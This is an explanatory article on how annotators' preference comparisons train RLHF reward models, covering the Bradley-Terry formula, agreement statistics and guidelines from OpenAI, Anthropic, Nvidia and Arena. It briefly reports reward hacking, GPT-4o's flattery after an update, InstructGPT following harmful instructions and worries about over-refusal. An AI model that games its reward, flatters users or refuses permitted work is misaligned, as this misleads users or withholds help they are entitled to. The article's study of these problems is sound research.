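# Guidelines and Training for People Who Compare Language-Model Responses

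## How annotators' comparisons become a reward model

Language-model developers pay people to compare responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then decides which response is better. Developers use these decisions, known as preference comparisons, to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became prominent after OpenAI used it in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

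Annotators, also called labelers, raters or crowdworkers, work from written guidelines on what to judge and how. Some guidelines run to many pages and set out the developer's own standard, while others do little more than ask which response the annotator prefers. This difference matters because a comparison records which response the annotator chose but usually not why, so choices based on the developer's standard enter training in the same form as choices based on the annotator's own.

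Developers ask for comparisons because judging responses is easier than writing them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that politeness, tone and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single "correct" response that a model could imitate. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two poems about a goldfish. There is no correct answer to which is better, but most readers will have a preference.

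### One comparison, from screen to score

In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert uses a simpler prompt, asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the color to how light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

The annotator sees the prompt, both responses and usually a scale. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early work. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only a winner and a loser. The winner may still be a bad response, because when both are wrong the annotator picks the less wrong one.

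In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The comparison dataset covered about 33,000 prompts, and the whole project employed about 40 contractors.

Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model (or "preference model" in Anthropic's papers), which gives any response a score. They commonly build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number.

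No annotator supplies such a number, so the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets A's chance of winning equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is e^r, where r can be any number, then

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

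where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) produces the second form. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A gap of 1 means 73% for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The reward model uses the difference between two responses' scores to predict which one an annotator will choose. Adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by shifting the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

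Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

with a natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen response is one point ahead and rises to 1.31 when it is one point behind.

Suppose that a hundred annotators compare the two explanations of the blue sky, and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A equals the observed share, so sigmoid(gap) = 0.73 and the gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about +1. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 73 choices of A but increase it by more on the other 27, so the average loss rises from 0.58 at a gap of 1 to 0.86 at a gap of 3.

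The developer then revises the guidelines, instructing annotators to mark down technical terms that the user did not ask for. This time only 27 of the hundred choose A, and the fitted gap becomes log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. The responses are unchanged, and the annotators may even hold the same private opinion of them as before.

Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels for one pair, but the same arithmetic applies because the reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs. New guidelines therefore affect the model by shifting annotators' choices in a consistent direction across thousands of single judgments.

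The formula also assumes, as Liu and colleagues discuss at length, that all annotators choose by the same underlying scores. If fifty annotators read the guidelines one way and always choose A, while fifty read them another way and always choose B, the fitted gap is zero, just as if all hundred had tossed coins. One fix is to give each annotator a reliability β and set the chance of choosing A at sigmoid(β × gap). With a gap of 1, an annotator whose β is 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one whose β is 0 is guessing. This handles carelessness better than it handles annotators who want different things, so some researchers fit reward models to individuals or subgroups. Another approach is to write detailed guidelines that give everyone one standard to apply before any modeling starts.

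### From reward model to assistant

In the last stage the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a check, this process tends to find responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximizes the average, over prompts x and responses y, of

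r(x, y) − τ log(π(y given x) / π_start(y given x))

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, π_start is the probability the model assigned before this stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative, makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

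To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to imitate responses that labelers had written, and then trained it further using the reward model. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

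### What the developer decides

Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts the developer's decisions into four sets. The developer must decide:

- who annotates, including how many people, with what qualifications, and whether they should represent the wider population;
- what to tell them, including which qualities to judge, in what words and in what answer format;
- how to check them, for example against one another or against "gold" labels that the developer's own staff wrote;
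- how to combine their labels when several people judge the same item, whether by majority vote or by keeping the share who chose each response.

Coyne argues that the right decisions depend on the annotators' role, which developers rarely make explicit. Annotators may stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The designers can then overrule them freely, and gold labels are the natural way to test them. This role suits prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies the guidelines' standard regardless of their own views. Annotators may instead represent the public, which may give their choices weight. This role suits descriptive annotation, in which annotators report their own judgment and their differences count as data. Coyne's third possibility is that annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community finds it offensive.

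Low agreement among annotators suggests unclear guidelines or careless work if the developer wants them to apply its own standard, but it may accurately reflect real differences among people if the developer wants to know what a population prefers.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high and noted that researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

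Percent agreement has an obvious weakness, which is that two people who guess will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far two annotators' agreement exceeds chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. For example, two annotators might agree on 73% of comparisons and each choose the first response half the time. By chance, they would both choose the first response in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both choose the second in another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

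Now suppose two annotators mark a hundred responses as harmless or harmful. Both say "harmless" for 85 responses, both say "harmful" for 5, and they split on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, compared with 73% in the first case, but their kappa is slightly lower. Each says "harmless" 90% of the time, so chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Agreement percentages are therefore a poor basis for comparing guidelines when the tasks have different mixes of labels. Kappa has limits too, since the same skill at spotting harm can produce different kappas depending on how common harmful responses are.

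Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to items that several people label. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs who agree. If three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, a share of 0.33. Fleiss' kappa averages these shares over all items, computes chance agreement from the overall frequency of each label, and then uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

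On a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 are nearly the same judgment, while 1 and 5 are opposites, yet ordinary kappa treats both pairs as equal disagreements. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the total weighted disagreement to the total expected by chance. It can be high even when annotators often differ by a point, so it is not interchangeable with an unweighted kappa on the same ratings.

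None of these statistics shows which standard annotators share. In the blue-sky example, 73% of annotators chose A under the old guidelines, so two annotators picked at random would agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Under the new guidelines 27% chose A, which reverses the sign of the reward gap but leaves the probability of agreement at about 61%.

### Human comparisons in 2026

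Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for matching a known solution or passing tests. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its language models, describes a single stage of such training that covers mathematics, code and search, as well as safety and chat. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI grader applies to each response.

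AI graders now also do much of the comparing. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, describes AI feedback as the eventual default, and one reason he gives is cost. He estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that a model can learn in training. Some studies find that it works best to send difficult cases to people and the rest to AI. No study has established the right balance across all domains, and according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

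For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgment as text, on human preference datasets that included newly collected comparisons. Nvidia used it throughout the main reinforcement-learning stage and again in a final RLHF-only stage. An earlier report in the series, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), cites evidence that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. Training still rewards the model for matching the preference rankings in the data, so the annotators' standard matters here too.

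Outsiders know much less about most other developers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning as part of the training text. Published guidelines are even rarer. Lambert notes in his eighth lecture that labs normally don't release the detailed instructions that buyers and vendors agree on, though OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions early on.

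## Detailed written guidelines, from InstructGPT onward

Ouyang and colleagues published about a page of the instructions their labelers followed when judging the finished InstructGPT models. The labelers read a task a user had submitted, worked out what the user wanted, and compared several outputs by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. The instructions defined each of these three criteria with examples and gave rules for cases where the criteria conflicted.

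A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps them finish the task. Most of the examples concern misreading the user. Labelers should reward an output that answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and should not assume that "the president" means the American one. They should mark down rambling and invented context, such as a made-up prior engagement in a draft reply to someone's email. Invention is acceptable when the task requires it, as in an email to Socrates.

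A truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead. A summary should keep to the text it summarizes. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise, since she never did, and not just reply that the reasons are unclear.

Harmlessness has the broadest definition, covering physical, psychological and social harm to people, and damage to property, the environment and institutions that people depend on. The examples are more ordinary: insults, threats, bad real-world advice, encouragement of illegal activity, and sexual or violent content that the user did not ask for, though a violent story is acceptable if the user requests one.

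### The priority rule, applied twice

By default, labelers rank the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. The more helpful output wins only if all of these conditions hold:

- it is much more helpful than the other;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

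A user might ask which films Alfred Hitchcock made in the 1950s. Response A lists all eleven with a sentence on each, but dates *Vertigo* to 1957 instead of 1958. Response B gives only two titles, with the right years. A ranks higher because it is much more helpful, its error is small, and film trivia is not high-stakes.

Now the user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can safely take in a day. A explains how to space the doses, what not to combine them with and when to see a doctor, but gives a daily maximum slightly above the correct one. B gives only the correct maximum. Even if a labeler judges the gaps in helpfulness and accuracy to be the same as before, the exception no longer applies because the user is asking for medical advice, so B ranks higher.

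The rule sets no thresholds for "much" and "slightly." A labeler who thinks a wrong year is a serious fault in a list of films by decade could cite the same rule to rank B first in the Hitchcock case too.

When two outputs are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers must decide which is more likely to harm the end user, meaning the people the task affects most in the real world, and rank it lower. If the task doesn't make this clear, they mark a tie. For borderline cases, they ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

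### A different order in training

All of this applied to the final evaluations. When labelers compared responses for the reward model, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. A probably wins both comparisons under that order, including the one about ibuprofen, and the reward model is trained on that choice.

Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluations because that was what they really cared about. Doing the same in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which raised design problems they left for later. Applications carry different levels of risk, so they thought what a model refuses should probably be adjustable after training. They also worried that a model might over-generalize and refuse harmless requests.

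InstructGPT usually followed instructions even where harm could result, which "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" describes as perhaps the model's greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first. But the paper reports no second model trained on labels made under the order of priorities used for evaluation, so it is unclear how much the labeling instructions contributed. The paper calls for more study of that question.

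### Yes/no questions and revisions

In the evaluations, labelers also rated each output's quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it. Four of these asked whether the output attempted the wrong task, satisfied the constraints in the prompt, made things up, or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. The other seven covered sexual content, violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, denigration of a protected class, harmful advice, opinions and moral judgments. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on the first four. The content covered by the other seven was too rare to show significant differences between models.

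Earlier in the project, labelers had answered a single question about whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped it because it required too much speculation. Many prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers try out OpenAI's models, and labelers could not know how a customer would use the text. A toxic paragraph is harmful in a deployed chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity filter. The narrower questions are mostly about features that a labeler can see in the output, but they can miss harms outside the list. For example, a politely worded phishing email would pass most of them.

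OpenAI revised the instructions throughout the project. Researchers rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages, changed the fields that labelers filled in, and came to better understand what they wanted to measure. They also answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so the written instructions were only part of the guidance labelers received.

### Later guidelines

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published a much longer set of guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, along with Nvidia's open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Annotators first decide whether to judge the task. They skip it if, for example, it contains personal information, asks for more than 2,000 words, depends on events after July 2024, or requests copyrighted text, unsafe content, or medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. They do so regardless of the user's purpose, so they would skip a novelist's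 question about how a fictional hero could build a bomb.

Annotators would therefore never compare answers to the ibuprofen question. They avoid the hardest trade-off in the InstructGPT instructions, but the dataset also provides little direct evidence about which medical answers people should prefer.

For the tasks that remain, annotators rate each response on several qualities and then rank the two by a fixed order of priorities. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity normally matter only when everything else is equal. Annotators weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. If a user asks who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament, a response naming Spain with the wrong date and city ranks above one naming England with both right.

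Annotators base the strength of their preference on the gap between the two responses' overall helpfulness scores, which use a five-point scale. A gap of at most one point means "slightly better", one or two points "better", and two or more "much better". The ranges overlap, so a gap of one point fits two labels. InstructGPT labelers could sometimes mark a tie, but these annotators cannot do so when both responses are acceptable. If they see no difference, they should slightly prefer the shorter response. Over thousands of near-ties, this rule could lead a reward model to score shorter responses higher.

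OpenAI had meanwhile moved from weighing qualities toward prescribing responses by topic. In February 2023, after complaints about political bias in ChatGPT, it released the part of its guidelines for human reviewers on political and controversial subjects. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reports that the guidelines dated from July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them in December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT should describe viewpoints on "culture war" topics such as abortion without judging one group good or bad. It could argue for using more fossil fuels. It should not argue for genocide or terrorism in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments that historical people and movements had made. It should refuse requests for hateful or violent content, a behavior that Ouyang and colleagues had put off.

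In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the company intends it as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF. The draft itself, reposted as OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), refers to "data labelers" and says that OpenAI had not yet used it in that form, although parts came from existing RLHF documentation.

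Later versions leave the annotators' role less clear. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company trains its models toward these principles and that the public text may omit details. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec is written mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers, and is not a complete account of training. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of the standard OpenAI wants, but weaker evidence of the instructions an annotator sees in 2026.

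The 2024 announcement illustrates many principles with pairs of ideal and non-ideal responses. In one example, a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. The ideal response explains that there are many possible causes, describes the most typical one and recommends seeing a doctor if the symptoms persist. The non-ideal response is a one-line diagnosis. OpenAI handles a medical question by showing what a good answer looks like, whereas the InstructGPT labelers applied a stricter accuracy rule to such questions and Nvidia's annotators skip them.

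### The case for detail

The usual argument for detailed guidelines is consistency. OpenAI argues that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, so specific policies reduce variation across similar prompts by settling many judgment calls in advance. It also proposes that a rule has enough substance if one reader can answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Be helpful and safe" fails this test because people can agree on the phrase and still disagree about nearly every hard case.

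Wang and colleagues found weak evidence that annotators notice what their guidelines emphasize. Their annotators for programming tasks had extra instructions to check whether code contained enough comments. These annotators used words about length or detail in 38% of their written justifications, compared with 31% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues think the extra instructions are the likely reason, but other differences between programming and general tasks could also explain the gap.

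Published guidelines also let users tell whether a behavior they dislike is a mistake or a policy. The reviewer guidelines that OpenAI released explicitly prohibited favoring any political group, and OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes any bias that emerges anyway as a bug. Writing the rules down also makes it possible to compare them with public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec. Most of the views matched, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

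### Gaps, conflicts and length

No guidelines cover every prompt. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, explaining that reviewers worked from a few broad categories and discussed their questions in weekly meetings, and that the model had to generalize from their ratings. Its guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as refusing requests for illegal content, to general ones, such as taking no position on controversial topics. Reviewers still had to decide which topics were controversial. OpenAI later compared the Model Spec to a constitution, which needs case law to settle disputes that its drafters did not foresee.

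More rules also mean more conflicts. One principle in the 2024 draft was that the assistant should not try to change anyone's mind. In the example in OpenAI's announcement, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has mentioned the scientific consensus. The ideal response says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and the non-ideal response calls the claim a misconception that contradicts the evidence. A labeler following the InstructGPT instructions, under which responses should refute false premises, would probably prefer the second response. OpenAI knew that the principle was contentious and asked for feedback on it. Two years later, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) listed an August update to the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

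Developers can resolve conflicts by adding priorities, exceptions and examples, but this makes the document longer. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec had 63 pages, up from about 10, according to Techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. Longer documents are harder to remember and to keep free of errors, and even short ones contain mistakes. A separate set of InstructGPT instructions, for rating toxic text, gives "continuity" a range of 0 to 2, then a few lines later gives 1 as the worst score and 7 as the best. In Nvidia's guidelines, the explanation of the Euro 2024 example mixes up the two responses. An attentive annotator can work out the meaning in both cases, but less obvious mistakes could cause annotators to disagree without anyone noticing.

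A clear rule can also have unintended effects. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward humility about what a model knows. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. They suspect that labelers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to favor it, though they did not test this.

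Guidelines also don't control training signals that come from other sources. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to their developers' published specifications, cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users give without reading any guidelines.

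### Recording which guideline applied

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that annotators record which guideline applies to an item instead of choosing its label, which shows whether they are following the guidelines. The researchers then convert the guidelines into labels with a mapping that the annotators never see. Hiding the labels matters because an annotator asked for both could choose a label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

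Ruggeri and colleagues tried this on 200 sentences from news articles, which annotators had to classify as subjective or objective under twelve guidelines. Two annotators chose labels in the usual way and two chose guidelines. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. On the final labels, alpha was 0.54 and 0.62 for the usual method in two batches of a hundred sentences, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the new method. Agreement on which guidelines to choose was much lower, at 0.29 and 0.39.

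The two annotators who recorded guidelines chose different ones in 115 cases, but still gave the same label in 66 of those cases. An ordinary agreement rate would have counted those 66 as agreement. The pair using the usual method said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

A batch took about 150 minutes to label with the extra information, compared with 60 for ordinary labeling. Four annotators are too few to show which method produces better labels, and their task was to classify, not to compare responses.

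Comparisons would need a different mapping, since either response could be better under a guideline about accuracy. Annotators could record which response is better on each point and by how much, and the developer could then apply the priorities. OpenAI could then have derived both its helpfulness-first and truthfulness-first rankings from the same judgments.

Nvidia's annotators already explain each preference in a sentence or two, which shows some of their reasoning. In a keyword search, Wang and colleagues found words about length or detail in 31% of these explanations, even though the guidelines seldom allow length to affect the ranking. Some annotators may have ignored that rule. Others may have written "detailed" or "thorough" to mean that a response was complete, which the guidelines do tell them to reward. Recording which guideline each annotator applied could separate these cases,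 which a keyword search cannot do.

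## Minimal instructions that ask for the annotator's own preference

A developer can also let annotators set most of the standard themselves. Anthropic did this when it collected comparisons to train a chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to test training techniques, not to define "helpful" and "harmless". They mostly let annotators interpret the two words as they saw fit.

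Anthropic's annotators asked a model for help with any task that text can handle, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. The model returned two replies to each message. The annotator chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

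Annotators also marked how strong each preference was, and Anthropic told them to choose a button near the middle when two replies were about equally good or bad. It then dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally. This removed most near-ties from the data, whereas Nvidia's rule for HelpSteer3 records them as slight preferences for the shorter response.

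### Why leave the standard open

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize or automate. Suppose one user asks how to wash a dog's bed, and another asks what to do with the bed now that the dog has died. Most people can tell which of two replies to the second user has the right tone, but few could write a rule for tone that works in both conversations and many others. If annotators judge only by written rules, the reward model learns only the part of good judgment that the researchers could put into words. Anthropic chose conversation as the task for the same reason, since almost everyone has practice at it.

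The other reason was that Bai and colleagues hoped varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. They vetted annotators by writing quality and did not filter them by their labels.

A crowd might make up for unreliable individuals. Suppose one response in a pair really is better, each annotator has a 63% chance of picking it, and annotators make their mistakes independently. A majority of five annotators is then right 73% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 91% of the time. Anthropic's annotators each judged the replies in their own conversation, so they did not vote on shared items. Instead, the reward model pooled their judgments by learning from many similar pairs.

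The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues report that annotators often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Adding more annotators with this habit would only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score links highly. When Anthropic reviewed its most prolific annotators, it also found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so one person's tastes could affect thousands of comparisons.

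### What 63% agreement means

Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 comparisons from the test set to see how closely the annotators' ideas matched their own. The researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor relative to similar projects. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappa is 0.26, compared with 0.45 for InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

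The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI measured agreement between labelers and Anthropic measured agreement between researchers and annotators. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their sample was unusually hard, because their preference model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Annotators who use their own idea of "helpful" also have no particular reason to agree with researchers.

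The usual quality checks worked poorly with this design. Anthropic tried having annotators review one another's conversations, but people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two sophisticated replies is harder. Filtering annotators by agreement could have removed those with the most valuable conversations. Anthropic also kept replacing the models that wrote the replies, so the comparisons kept changing.

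Some evidence suggests that pooling worked anyway. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, as would happen if individual errors partly cancel out. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic had written earlier, the model chose the intended response 86% of the time, compared with an average human score of 75%. Its three confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst one, it scored a polished but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections above an admission of ignorance.

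The model thus learned much of Anthropic's own standard from the annotators' choices. Anthropic did not collect a smaller, more heavily checked dataset for comparison, so it is unknown whether one would have been more efficient.

### How minimal the instructions were

Anthropic's annotators had more guidance than the phrase "their own intuitions" suggests. A pop-up gave the basic task and linked to a longer page with worked examples. There, Anthropic asked them whether a reply was the kind of thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help that a friend or an expert might make. Someone who describes a painful situation may want empathy, while someone with a practical question probably wants a concise answer.

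Other passages were plainly rules. Annotators were to fact-check specific claims, be suspicious of links and statistics, and never reward the model for pretending to have a family or to have looked something up. The assistant should always be polite and decline highly inappropriate requests. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic labeled an exact price "a terrible response", since the model had no access to fares, and ranked a rough estimate with a clear warning above a bare refusal. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators every day on Slack.

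Anthropic told annotators to choose the more helpful and honest response, but not how to decide when one response was more helpful and the other more honest. The Hitchcock example raises this problem, since one response lists eleven films with one wrong date and the other lists two films correctly.

Other instructions come closer to asking only for the annotator's own preference. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), a short sheet for the AI company Hugging Face, defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Annotators marked their choice on a slider from 1 to 8, with 4 and 5 meaning a near-tie. If they did not know the subject, they could do some light research or skip the task.

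Lambert based part of the sheet on the InstructGPT instructions. Under those instructions, labelers could settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive. In Lambert's sheet, that question became almost the whole standard. The sheet doesn't define truthfulness or harmlessness separately, but it does name a few faults, such as replies that break off mid-word or promise to do a task without doing it. An annotator could therefore choose either answer to the ibuprofen question, depending on whether they noticed the wrong dose and how much they cared about it.

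Public voting requires still less instruction. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a website, later called LMArena and now Arena, where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site then reveals the models' names. On its *How It Works* page, Arena asks voters to decide which answer best fits their needs and choose the one they prefer. LMArena defended open voting by arguing that human preferences are subjective, diverse and complex, so everyone should be able to contribute.

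Arena uses the votes mainly to rank models, but it also shares some of them with developers. Voters may reward whatever style they like, and Arena corrects for part of that effect when it computes the ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it includes style in its Bradley-Terry model, which predicts each vote from the gap in strength between two language models and from differences in how their answers look.

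A neutral question is most useful when the developer does not yet know what people want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like replies that draw on what an assistant remembers about them. Participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences, then compared pairs of replies to their own past questions. The same model wrote both replies, one with access to relevant memories and one without. The researchers told participants, "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user," and did not suggest that personalization was good.

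After removing failed attention checks and other unusable data, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people. When the model had ordinary instructions for using memories, participants preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply without it in 41.9%. The rest were ties. When the researchers told the model to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Guidelines that told participants to reward personalization could easily have hidden this result. The question was not perfectly neutral, though, because its first sentence told participants that the replies differed in their use of memory. The researchers had also selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the percentages do not describe everyday use.

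### Recording opinions or applying a standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) proposed calling annotation "descriptive" when it records people's own judgments, like a detailed survey, and "prescriptive" when it applies one standard. A researcher who wants to know what different people consider hateful needs descriptive data, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive data.

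Under a descriptive design, disagreement may be the finding. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country study in which views of sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Merging those answers into a single label would discard what the study was meant to find out. But disagreement can also come from carelessness, and an agreement statistic cannot distinguish careless answers from real differences of opinion.

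Röttger and colleagues warn developers against choosing neither design, because the resulting data neither captures an interpretable range of beliefs nor applies one belief consistently. Anthropic's helpfulness data has some of this problem. It is a weak survey because only one person judged each pair, while Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. It is also a weak application of Anthropic's standard, because Anthropic left much of that standard for the annotators to decide.

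*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) extends the distinction to language models and separates broad questions from specific ones. Arena asks voters broadly which answer they prefer. Anthropic asked more specifically which reply was more helpful, though annotators still supplied much of the meaning of "helpful". Answers to broad questions don't record why the annotator chose a response, and such questions may encourage shortcuts, such as picking the longer response.

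### Three roles for annotators

In the role Coyne calls "extension", annotators stand in for the designers. A descriptive question suits the other two roles, evidence and authority. The developer listens to annotators as evidence because their answers are probably informative, and as authority because of whom they represent, even when the developer disagrees with them.

The table adapts Coyne's recommendations to comparisons. It has two rows for evidence because evidence about a fact and evidence about public opinion require different methods.

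| Role | A suitable question | Suitable annotators | Checks | Combining labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response fits company policy better? | People who judge as the designers would | Gold labels and agreement | A single winner |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, which response is more accurate? | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement | Usually a single winner |
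| Evidence about opinion | Which response would most people find more offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share choosing each response |
| Authority | As a representative of the public, which response should the assistant give? | A random, representative sample | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

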